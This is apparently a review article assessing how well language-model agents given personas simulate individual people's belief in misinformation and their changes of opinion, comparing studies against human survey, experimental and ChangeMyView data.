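The profiles explained most of the variation in the agents' answers, with R² ranging from .580 to .874 across all three prompts, but very little of the variation in which people believed the health claims. Two people with the same age, politics and trust in science may still disagree about a rumour because of something outside the profile, such as having a cousin who is a pharmacist or being tired when filling in the survey. The agents were told to use only their profiles, so two agents with the same profile have no such reasons to disagree.

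This regularity would mislead anyone who used a simulation to decide whom to target. A health agency, for example, might use profiles to select the tenth of the population most likely to believe a rumour. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, the people selected would be about 1.6 standard deviations more susceptible than average at the simulation's R² of .831, but less than 0.5 at the human R² of .069. A campaign aimed at that tenth might miss most believers even if it looked very efficient in the simulation.

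Some of the inflation arises because the researchers averaged each agent's answers over all 13 configurations, while each person answered once. Averaging reduces random variation, which raises both R² and the correlation between belief and sharing. If a profile accounted for 40% of the variation in one model's answers and the rest were independent noise, it would account for about 90% of the variation in an average of 13. The real effect is probably smaller, because errors in different models are unlikely to be fully independent. Since most simulations run on a single model, it would be fairer to compare people with one model at a time.

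The agents' individual correlations were weak, but the last two columns show that a regression fitted to real answers ranked people only slightly better on belief in the health and climate claims. The models had seen none of the respondents' answers about those claims. The two columns use slightly different kinds of correlation, so small gaps mean little. For sharing, the regression did much better. Where a few hundred survey answers exist, the regression is cheaper and more accurate, so the agents are of most interest for claims that nobody has surveyed yet.

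### Friends who make no difference

To test which parts of the profile mattered, the researchers removed one block of features at a time and measured how much R² fell. For people, attitudes and behaviours and network features each accounted for a substantial part of the explained variance in every survey. For agents, attitudes and behaviours accounted for most of it, and removing the network features reduced R² little or not at all. This remained true when the researchers moved the network features to the end of the profile or summarised them in scores.

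Suppose two women share Marta's age, politics and distrust of drug companies, but one discusses health mostly with nurses and the other mostly with people who strongly believe in home remedies. Among real people, knowing whom they talk to helps predict who will believe and share a claim, but agents simulating these two women would give almost the same answers.

A model of spread could miss the places where a rumour survives if it makes susceptibility depend only on individual attitudes. Susceptibility would then cluster in the network only as far as those attitudes do. If a person's circle also matters, some groups of friends will be much more receptive than their individual attitudes suggest. A rumour that each sharer passes on to 0.9 others on average will die out in a well-mixed population, but it can keep going in a circle where the average is 1.5. A simulation that spreads the same susceptibility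 more evenly would miss that circle and the reason to send a correction there.

The survey comparison is limited evidence on this point because people choose friends who resemble them, so the network features may partly stand in for attitudes that the survey did not measure. The agents also read only a description of their contacts, whereas in a full simulation the contacts post messages, and agents often respond strongly to messages. The result is therefore a reason not to use a persona's list of friends as a substitute for simulating those friends.

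### Where the imbalance might come from

When Choi and colleagues pooled the human and simulated answers, the two sets differed most in the effects of well-known predictors such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use. Researchers also discuss these predictors most often when they write about misinformation, and the models may have learned from such texts to link them to it.

The researchers looked for signs of this in about 42,600 chains of reasoning that the models had written before answering. Three of the same models listed the profile features that each chain relied on, and a feature counted only if all three agreed. Political leaning and trust in science came up often, and friends and contacts much less often. The researchers then searched the public training data of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, and kept nearly 190 passages that mention a profile feature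 together with misinformation. Passages that mention trust in science, social media use or health literacy often implied how the feature relates to susceptibility, such as that people who trust science are less susceptible.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The search covered the training data of only one model family, and because every query included the word "misinformation" or "disinformation", it could only find passages in which somebody had already made the connection. Choi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They also suggest another explanation. A network described in text may be hard to use because the model has to combine details about several people and their ties, whereas trust in science is described in a single line.

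### Life stories and demographic labels

Earlier comparisons were more encouraging. Ma, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)*, tried to replace the people who take misinformation tests with invented characters. GPT-3.5 wrote 160 life stories, ten for each of 16 traits such as being elderly or distrusting scientists, and made up everything else about the character. GPT-4 then rated claims on five topics from each character's point of view. In a pilot with 30 questions about sharing, the model never refused to answer as a character with a life story, but refused 8 to 17 times with shorter persona formats from earlier work.

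The researchers compared each trait's effect among the agents with its effect in a published survey about COVID-19. Belief in false claims fell with age among both agents and people (regression coefficients of −0.30 for agents and −0.21 for people) and was lower among women (−0.18 and −0.16). Trust in scientists had less effect on the agents than on people (−0.10 and −0.24), the opposite of the exaggeration Choi and colleagues found two years later. Education slightly reduced belief among agents and slightly increased it among people.

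GPT-4's training data might have shown that the older claims were false, so the researchers also used claims that fact-checkers had examined less than a week before, and surveyed 200 people about them. The agents' average accuracy ratings were close to people's, and most traits had similar effects in both groups. Education was again the exception. More educated people were more likely to believe the false claims, while among agents education made no difference or reduced belief. The researchers suggest that their sample may explain this difference, because two thirds of the participants had a degree.

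Ma and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents can stand in for people in much of the early work on designing interventions. But no character in the test corresponds to a real person, so the comparison covers only averages and the effects of traits. The agents also seem too alike. Within a group of ten characters who shared a trait, the standard deviation of the ratings was between 0.10 and 0.60 on the seven-point scale. In the health survey that Choi and colleagues used, people's average ratings over five claims had a standard deviation of 0.85, and demographics and attitudes explained little of that variation. This comparison is rough because the claims were different. Ma and colleagues' published analysis also contains an error, since the statistics for how strongly each trait affected the ratings are identical for genetically modified food and climate change in every row.

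*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) used much less detailed personas. Its framework, PANDORA, gave each agent only a demographic label such as rural, urban, young or old. The agent read a rumour with arguments for and against it and decided whether the rumour was true. On a set of rumours about news events and disasters, urban, young and male personas were right more often than rural, old and female ones, and the same was true of the human participants. The researchers concluded that the agents closely reflected human patterns.

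Individual judgements matched much less well. The researchers measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was .406 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, .117 with Llama 3 70B and .034 with Qwen2.5 72B. The people had also read arguments written by a language model, while the agents had read arguments written by people. In this early version, only two people from each demographic group had read the arguments. The version that Borah and colleagues published in 2026 reports that accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between groups of agents. This shows that the label in the prompt matters, but the difference is realistic only if the corresponding groups of people differ by about as much.

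PANDORA also paired agents for discussion. Pairs with the same demographic label generally improved less than mixed pairs after reading model-written arguments, and got worse after reading human-written ones. The researchers describe this as an echo chamber. The evidence that people behave similarly comes from earlier studies of online networks, since no human pairs had the same discussions.

### Predicting one judgement at a time

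*Belief-Sim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from the same group, adds beliefs to the demographic labels. It was tested on true-or-false judgements from 318 participants in PANDORA and 409 people who had taken the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), a standard test of the ability to tell real headlines from fake ones. One kind of belief was the participant's own judgement of two other claims. The other was the most common answer that people in the participant's demographic group gave to questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Marta's agent might learn, for example, how satisfied women typically are with their lives, or how corrupt they think the media are.

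Adding group beliefs and demographics to a prompt that contained nothing about the person raised the share of judgements predicted correctly from 56.8% to 65.6% on PANDORA and from 88.9% to 90.9% on MIST. The researchers sorted the survey questions into seven types of belief, and these headline figures are for the type that worked best. Averaging the main results for all seven models gives gains of only about 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points. The paper names emotions and moral values as the best type in one place, and conspiracy thinking, trust and thinking style in another. Demographics alone slightly reduced accuracy on average, which fits with a separate finding that demographic personas did not improve simulated belief updates.

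The high scores on MIST are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B matched 96% of the participants' judgements with no information about the participants. If that figure is right, almost everyone gave the same answers, and there was hardly any difference in susceptibility to simulate. But models trained on the judgements were only about 80% accurate on held-out answers, mostly from MIST, in the two datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, the paper also reports exactly the same score for how often an openly available model matched the participants and how often it matched the truth, which is implausible unless people were almost always right. Some of the scores may therefore measure how often the model matched the truth, not the participants.

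The best result, 92.4%, came from a model trained in two stages. The researchers first trained a small added layer to predict how each demographic group answers the World Values Survey, then trained another to predict participants' judgements of headlines. They tested the model on new participants, but the headlines overlapped with those used in training, so it could have learned how often people believe each headline. The overlap does not explain the improvement over a simpler one-stage version, which had the same overlap and reached 72%. But the test does not show how well the model would predict whether people believe a new rumour.

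Borah and colleagues also tested whether the demographic labels encouraged stereotypes. They selected headlines on which two groups, such as more and less educated participants, had given the same mix of answers, then switched the group named in the prompt. Because the groups had not differed, the switch should not have changed the agents' answers. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in a third of cases, while Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B never did. The sample was small, but a model that responds this way could make simulated groups differ where real ones do not.

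### Personality and motivated reasoning

Personas can include personality traits as well as demographics and attitudes. In *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs* (2025), Pratelli and Petrocchi gave agents the "Big Five" personality scores of people who had rated the accuracy of headlines in published studies. The outcome was discernment, the ability to rate true headlines as true and false ones as false. Agents reproduced the links between discernment and both agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the effects of other traits differed from those in people.

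Results are also mixed for motivated reasoning, people's tendency to judge evidence in favor of the conclusion they want. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* after testing eight models with political and demographic personas. Personas reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret figures from a gun control study correctly when the right answer suited their assigned side.

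*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used language models to repeat experiments in which people had received a cue intended to give them a particular motive. The models did not respond as people had, even when given demographic personas.

The two findings may be compatible. A model playing a conservative can give the answer it associates with conservatives, which will look like motivated reasoning whenever that answer is wrong. Giving that answer requires no motive, so there is no reason to expect the effect to grow stronger when a prompt makes the motive more important. A simulation could then show partisan disagreement about a rumour but respond wrongly to any intervention that tries to change people's reasons for reading it, such as an appeal to be accurate.

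### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they measure. Suppose ten people judge the onion claim and only Marta believes it. A model that predicts nobody will believe the claim has 90% accuracy, but it doesn't identify who is susceptible. Another model predicts that only Marta's neighbour will believe the claim. It gets the proportion of believers exactly right, but its accuracy is only 80% because it is wrong about both Marta and her neighbour.

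Accuracy is a weak test when most people give the same answer, as they may on MIST, and comparing distributions is a weak test of individual differences. A model can do well on group comparisons like those in PANDORA if it captures which groups tend to be more susceptible, even if it is wrong about most individuals in them. It can also match the direction of an effect, which is mostly what Ma and colleagues compared, while making the effect several times too large. Choi and colleagues used some of these measures too, and their agents looked reasonable on them. They found problems when they examined how the agents' answers related to each other and to the profiles.

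Ma and colleagues take it as a sign of realism that characters who distrust scientists rated false claims about the war in Ukraine at 5.30 for accuracy but only 2.20 for willingness to share. These averages could differ even if belief and sharing were perfectly correlated across individuals. If three agents rate a claim 5, 6 and 7 for accuracy and 2, 3 and 4 for sharing, they are all reluctant to share it, but each agent's accuracy rating still exactly predicts its sharing rating. Detecting the problem that Choi and colleagues found requires measuring the correlation across individuals.

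The appropriate measure depends on the simulation's purpose. A forecast of how many people will believe a rumour needs an accurate distribution of belief. A model of how the rumour spreads also needs to reproduce which people believe it, where they are in the network, and how many people share it without believing it.

### Richer profiles

Giving the model longer profiles of people is unlikely to solve the problem on its own, because the profiles in the three surveys were already detailed. Researchers have tried to find out which information helps.

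Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a human survey on 64 topics to estimate a belief network, a map of which opinions tend to go together. They then gave each agent a person's real opinion on one topic and tested it on the others. Demographic information alone did not align the agents' opinions with people's. Giving an agent one real opinion worked much better, but only for topics close to that one on the map. For example, telling Marta's agent that she thinks vaccines are dangerous might help it predict her view of the onion claim, but telling it her opinion on income tax probably would not.

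This may explain an odd result in *BeliefSim*, where a participant's own judgements of two other claims helped less than the typical survey answers of their demographic group. Borah and colleagues suggest that two judgements were often too few, or too unrelated to the new claim. Choosing claims that are close together in a belief network could test this.

Adding related beliefs to agents' profiles should help a model rank people correctly, but the agents' answers will still be too regular, because agents that follow their profiles too closely will also follow the added beliefs too closely. Researchers might have to add human-like variation deliberately, for example by drawing each agent's answer from a range of probable answers. The size of that range would have to come from human data.

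*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, first released in 2024, used far more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, which the participants had answered twice, two weeks apart. The researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's consistency. For example, if a participant repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68% of them, the agent scores 0.85. Agents built from interviews averaged 0.85, compared with about 0.71 for agents given only demographic information. Interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between political and racial groups.

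Dividing agents' scores by people's own consistency is a useful correction because a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. The comparison by Choi and colleagues doesn't make this correction, so some of the unexplained variation among their respondents may come from careless or unstable answers. But the General Social Survey mostly asks about long-standing attitudes and circumstances, which people have had years to settle, while a rumour may be new to them. A high score on the survey also doesn't show whether an agent would distinguish between believing a claim and sharing it.

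Interviews might help agents represent personal networks. A language model can use a statement like "My sister is a nurse and I always check with her" more easily than a list of contacts and who knows whom. Researchers could test this by interviewing the respondents of a network survey and repeating the analysis, to see whether friends begin to matter and whether R² falls towards the human level. This would take a lot of time, since even 100 interview-based agents would require 200 hours of interviews.

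## Comparisons with individual people who changed their minds

A survey records what people believe at one moment. To predict the effect of a rumour or a fact-check, a simulation must also reproduce how beliefs change, including whose beliefs change and by how much. Testing this requires asking the same person about their belief before and after they read a message. The agent must start from the person's first answer and read the same message.

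### One agent for each of 391 people

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 391 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The participants considered whether everyone should receive a universal basic income, whether penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and whether drugs such as Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. The researchers chose topics that would engage people but were not so closely tied to their identity that nobody would change their minds.

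For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and said how familiar they were with the subject. They then read three comments from ChangeMyView, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Some people received comments mostly in favour, some mostly against, and others fairly neutral ones. A random half of the participants saw each statement in reverse, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." At the end, everyone answered questions about their background and took a short personality test.

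This produced 1,173 belief updates, and six language models simulated every one. The prompt contained the participant's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, along with the same three comments. The model returned a final stance, a ranking of the comments and a reason in the participant's voice.

### Small average errors and large individual ones

In the main test, the researchers checked for directional bias, which is whether the agents' final stances were too high or too low on average. They subtracted each agent's final stance from the participant's and averaged the differences. If agents and people were interchangeable, swapping their answers would make no difference, so the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the differences many times and recalculated the average each time. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that were at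 least as far from zero as the original. Because they tested six models, they required a p-value below 0.0083 instead of the usual 0.05.

| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | p | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | < 0.001 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.741 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.021 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
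| GPT-5 mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | 0.819 |

Only Llama 3.3 70B was biased by this standard, and by just 0.12 points on a scale four points wide. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this test. Suppose that after reading the comments, Priya ends at 1 and Tom at −1. One model gives Priya −1 and Tom 1. The differences are 2 and −2, so the average difference is zero, although the mean absolute error is 2. Another model gives Priya 0 and Tom −2. Both values are one point too low, so the average difference and the mean absolute error are both 1. With a few hundred people like Priya and Tom, the test would show a bias in the second model but none in the first, whose errors are twice as large.

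Errors partly cancelled out for GPT-5 mini, which had the smallest average difference of the six models but the second-largest mean absolute error. Errors also cancelled across topics and sets of comments. When Pohl and colleagues analysed these separately, they found differences between agents and people that did not appear in the combined results.

Newer and larger models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a lightweight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Within a family, though, larger models usually made smaller individual errors. Size had no consistent relation to directional bias, which the researchers confirmed with more models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

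A mean absolute error of 0.64 is hard to judge because Pohl and colleagues compare the models with each other but not with a forecast that nobody will change their stance. That forecast's error would equal the average size of people's real changes, and on a different set of discussions, such a forecast did nearly as well as the Belief Engine. The models' errors therefore don't show how much their predictions improved on the starting stances given in the prompt.

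### Too many small changes

The overall distribution of final stances differed from the human one in all six models. Most put too many agents at the neutral point and too few at "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", though Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini were partial exceptions.

On every topic, people were far more likely than agents to give the same answer before and after reading. When people did change their answers, they tended to move further than agents, which often moved by a single point. The researchers suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may treat the option of changing a stance as a request to change it, but they did not test this.

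A simulation whose agents make frequent small changes in stance can get the average change right and still mislead anyone studying a rumour. Suppose three people strongly believe the onion claim (a stance of 2), and anyone with a stance above 1.5 shares it. After a fact-check, two stay at 2 and one drops to −1, so the average falls by one point and two people keep sharing. If the simulation instead moves all three agents from 2 to 1, the average falls by the same amount, but nobody shares the claim any more, and the fact-check would appear to have stopped the rumour.

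Agents and people also disagreed about which comments were convincing. The researchers measured this with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

If Priya ranks three comments A, B, C and her agent ranks them B, A, C, the two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 0.33. Random rankings average zero. The six models averaged between −0.036 and 0.020, so their rankings matched the participants' about as well as random rankings would.

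The participants disagreed a lot, with some putting first a comment that others put last. No single ranking could have matched them all well, so a model that knew nothing about the individual would unavoidably have had a low correlation. These models were given a persona for each participant, but they still tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona they were playing. Nobody has shown that an agent's opinion changes more in response to the comments it ranks highest, so it is also unclear how much the rankings matter.

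The wording of the statement affected some agents more than it affected people. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's agents lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of one, but by only 0.05 when it was against. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. Chuang and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-3.5, whose agents changed their beliefs less when a false belief was worded as a denial of a true statement. A researcher could easily check for this by running every rumour in both forms.

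### What the persona added

Pohl and colleagues then removed parts of the persona, always leaving the starting stance and the participant's familiarity with the topic. They did this with three models. The figures are again average differences between people and agents:

| Information about the person | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and personality | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
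| Personality only | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Demographics only | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Llama 3.3 70B was significantly biased in every version. Qwen3-32B became significantly biased when the researchers removed demographics, but not when they also removed personality, which is hard to explain if demographics were reducing the bias. GPT-5 mini showed no significant bias in any version. The researchers conclude that demographics and personality had no consistent effect.

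This fits the human data, in which no demographic or personality trait clearly predicted how people's stances changed, apart from a difference between part-time and full-time workers. Knowing these traits therefore could not have helped much. Yet agreeableness predicted stance changes in the Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B agents, and ethnicity and education predicted them in the GPT-5.2 agents.

However, the average difference is a poor measure of what a persona contributes. A persona should help a model tell one person from another, and personas could improve the predictions for two people without changing the average difference if the original errors were in opposite directions. Mean absolute errors for the same four versions would be a better test.

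### Starting stances and simulation drift

In the experiments so far, each agent began with its participant's real stance. Many simulations lack this data, so Pohl and colleagues also had all six models infer the starting stances from the personas and the participants' familiarity with the topics. Every model's distribution differed clearly from the human one, with too few extreme opinions. After the agents read the comments and updated these inferred stances, their final stances were significantly biased in all six models (p < 0.0001), including the five that had passed the test when given real starting stances.

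This is strong evidence that a simulation needs real starting stances, but weaker evidence of how agents update, because the final error may just be the starting error carried forward. If Priya starts at 2 and stays there, while her agent starts at 0 and stays there, the agent ends two points off even though it reacted exactly as she did.

The researchers also warn of simulation drift, in which errors build up over many rounds and move simulated stances away from those people would hold. After the first round, each agent starts from the stance the model gave it in the previous round, so errors carry over. If a model pulled every stance 10% closer to neutral each round, an agent that should stay at 2 would be at 1.8 after one round, which is a smaller error than the average in this experiment. After ten rounds it would be at 0.7.

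Simulation drift is an inference here, because every participant and agent updated only once per topic. The researchers also write that accuracy gets continuously worse as stances move away from their human starting point, but they compared only real stances with invented ones and tested nothing in between. Errors might stop growing after a few rounds, or partly cancel. They could not grow without limit in a design that keeps permanent weight on the starting opinion, as the Friedkin-Johnsen rule does.

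*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a measurement with human data. The researchers recorded 697 groups of four Americans. Each group discussed one of 107 topics, such as whether the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. Each person privately gave an opinion from 1 to 6, spent three rounds posting and chatting with a different group member each time, and then privately gave an opinion again. The researchers built an agent for each participant from the person's demographics, initial opinion and reasons for it. In one condition, agents saw what the real people had written up to that point. In the other, after the first post, they saw only what they and the other agents had written.

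Errors were consistently larger when agents built on their own conversation. This is consistent with simulation drift, although comparing two conditions over three rounds cannot show whether the errors keep growing. The agents also agreed with each other too much. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among people and 0.34 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. People tended to move towards their partner's view, but less strongly than the agents did. One participant began by strongly rejecting the idea that mainstream news organisations do a good job and was still calling them biased in the third round. By then the corresponding agent had announced "a change of heart" and moved from 1 to 6.

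The same researchers trained the model further on what people in other groups had written. The standard deviation then fell by 0.06, slightly less than it did among humans, and individual errors also shrank. Agents still did worse when they had to continue from their own messages. The training also requires a large set of real discussions, which nobody has for a new rumour.

### Replies that earned a delta

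People on the forum ChangeMyView argue for their own reasons, whereas participants in a paid study know they will be asked for their opinion twice. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Chen and colleagues had eight models play the poster and judge 3,016 pairs of replies, then checked the models' judgments against these awards.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

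κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of judgements that agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so pₑ is 0.5 however easily a model is persuaded. A model that accepted a random 80% of replies, for example, would be right about 80% of the successful half and 20% of the other half, or 50% overall. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41.1% of the time and therefore agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time. This gives κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o mini, was wrong 46.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.079. Tossing a coin would give a 50% error rate and a kappa of zero.

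It is hard to know how high kappa could have gone. The prompts contained the poster's argument but nothing else about the poster, and nobody asked human readers to predict the deltas from the same information. Some of the error must come from the posters' unpredictability, but not all of it, because the models agreed with each other (pairwise kappa 0.190 to 0.548) more than with the posters. The models seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from the posters'.

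Models with similar error rates made opposite kinds of mistakes. Three models had what Chen and colleagues call a resistant profile, meaning they rejected replies that had persuaded the poster more often than they accepted replies that had not. The most extreme was GLM-4.7, which wrongly rejected replies in 30.9% of all its judgements and wrongly accepted them in 13.4%. Four models, including GPT-5.5, had the opposite, receptive profile. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 8.0% and 37.6%. MiniMax-M2.5 made both kinds of error equally often, but it was the least stable model, giving the same judgement in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies.

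The difference would be much more visible outside a balanced sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. If only 50 out of every 1,000 replies on a forum changed the poster's mind, Gemini would produce about 756 changes and GLM-4.7 about 274. A health agency that tested a correction on either model would overestimate its effect, and by much more with Gemini.

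### What persuades people and models

Chen and colleagues next looked at which features of a post and reply were associated with a change of mind. They estimated an odds ratio for each feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with higher odds of a change, and a ratio below 1 with lower odds. The odds ratios for the models pool results from all eight models.

| Feature | People | Models |
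|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Original post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99* | 1.16 |

\* Not statistically significant.

People and models both responded to long replies with links. The clearest difference is that posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that their own post had not, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the post. A simulation of corrections might therefore rate a flat denial of the onion claim too highly, because the denial mostly repeats the claim, while an explanation of how flu really spreads uses many words that the claim doesn't. But these are correlations in replies that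 people chose to write, and a reply with new words may also have had a better argument.

The researchers also say that models favour formatting such as bullet points more than people do. Their odds ratios, 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models, don't really support this. The human result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the models' result is based on eight times as many judgements, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

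Another language model sorted the replies by their use of reasoning, emotion and credibility. Replies that used only emotion persuaded 42% of posters but 24% of the models playing them, though there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined all three appeals were far more common, and they persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Testing the claim about credibility requires experiments that change only a credibility cue, because replies with all three appeals may differ from others in many ways.

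The models were harder to persuade as outside observers than as the poster, but not necessarily more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was wrong 45.6% of the time as the poster, mostly through wrongful acceptances, and 46.8% of the time as an observer, mostly through wrongful rejections. Acceptance fell most for replies that contained reasoning. Most of the odds ratios moved closer to the human ones, but the models' preference for posts with "I" and "my" grew stronger.

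The shift probably occurs because a model playing the poster receives the challenge as a message addressed to it, and training tends to make models accommodate whoever is addressing them. People show the opposite pattern, usually expecting a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves.

### Advice, briefings and articles about pasta

Agents also follow advice too readily when the question has a numerical answer. In a typical advice-taking task, a person estimates, say, the calories in a meal, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. If someone says 400, hears 600 and settles on 450, they have moved a quarter of the way. Rieger and Roesler (2026) compared agents with people on such a task in *ChatGPT is a people pleaser, especially when taking human vs. AI advice*. According to Pohl and colleagues, the agents moved towards the advice far more readily than people,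 varied less and rarely kept their first estimate. Following advice may well make estimates more accurate, but agents that follow it more than people do still simulate people poorly.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people talked to chatbots that took the opposite side on an issue. Their opinions moved 0.12 points more than those of people who only read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbots' positions moved by 1.20 points. The chatbots weren't simulating particular people, so this result shows only how readily models change position in conversation.

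In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) found that the error can also go in other directions. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters read balanced policy briefings and discussed them. The researchers gave agents the participants' demographics and the briefings, and compared answers before and after. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points among agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, five to seven times as much. Agents running on DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, and those running on GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile.

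The comparison is uneven because the participants also spent time in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the agents only read. This makes the excessive softening more striking, since the agents moved further after receiving less. But GPT-5.1's result is harder to interpret, because meeting people from the other party may have softened the participants, and the agents had no such meetings.

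Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. With both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents' hostility then fell by 0.75 points, over three times the human change after the real event. These articles give no reason to think better of the other party, so some of what looks like persuasion in a simulation may be a reaction to having any text at all in the prompt.

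A simulated correction therefore needs a control group that reads irrelevant text. If agents' belief in the onion claim falls by 0.15 after they read a fact-check and by 0.12 after they read a pasta recipe, the content of the fact-check accounts for only 0.03 of the drop. Neither Pohl and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included such a control, so it is unclear how much of their agents' readiness to change was a response to the arguments.

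### Too neutral or too extreme

Pohl and colleagues found too few extreme opinions, which they note conflicts with earlier work. One simulation of echo chambers became slightly more polarised than classical numerical models, and another study found that ChatGPT's moral judgements were more extreme than people's.

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. A simulation can be more polarised than an equation-based model but less polarised than people. The moral judgements were more extreme than people's but clustered around a few values, which can happen if almost every agent condemns an act in the same strong terms. "Extreme" there describes the typical answer, whereas Pohl and colleagues found too few extreme answers, which is about how widely answers vary.

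Comparisons of groups show a similar combination of too little variance and caricatured groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that simulated opinions vary so much less than real ones that social groups look uniform. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people and 60–69% in models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. A review of earlier studies in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists both problems among the known faults.

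These faults can occur together. Suppose people belong to two equally large parties whose average stances on an issue are −0.3 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each party. Party explains about 8% of the variation, and if stances within each party follow a bell curve, 15% of people are beyond 1.5 in either direction. Now suppose the agents' party averages are −0.6 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Party explains 59% of the variation, so the agents look far more divided than the people, but only 4% of them are beyond 1.5. Researchers could correctly describe these agents as either too polarised or too moderate, depending on which measure they used.

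The topic probably matters as well. Pohl and colleagues avoided topics closely tied to identity. Someone's age and personality tell a model little about her opinion of penalty shootouts, for example, so a neutral answer is a safe guess. A party label suggests a much stronger answer when the question is about the other party. GPT-5.1's agents moved in the opposite direction to people on four of the five questions about the other party, compared with 12 of 47 questions about policy. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same agents both kinds of topic, with and without the party label.

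Another possible cause is the training that makes models helpful and agreeable, which might push them towards the middle. Pohl and colleagues tested this with versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. They found no general trend in how accurately the versions simulated people, and the cause remains unknown.

A simulation may contain too few committed believers in a nonpolitical rumour. If the rumour is partisan, the simulation may contain plenty of them but place nearly all on one political side, missing the people who believe it despite their politics.

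### Opinions are easier to test than rumours

These studies mostly concern questions on which reasonable people disagree. Unlike a well-known hoax, basic income has no correct answer for a model to drift towards. A model that shows no directional bias on basic income could still be badly biased on a vaccine rumour, and would probably accept the fact-check too easily.

The closest evidence comes from the 28% of ChangeMyView posts that made a factual claim. Models agreed with the posters about equally well on these posts, on value judgements and on policy proposals, which suggests that the mismatch is not confined to matters of taste. But two people who sorted a sample of the posts into these categories agreed only moderately (κ = 0.45), and inconsistent sorting could hide a real difference between the categories. The factual claims are also not necessarily false.

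Deltas are also unusual evidence because the person who awards one has publicly asked for counterarguments and then publicly admits to having been wrong. Someone who comes across a rumour in a family chat hasn't asked for counterarguments and can change their mind without telling anyone. Chen and colleagues counted only deltas for direct replies to the post, so a reply that began a long and eventually successful exchange could appear in the data as a failure. A delta also doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal.

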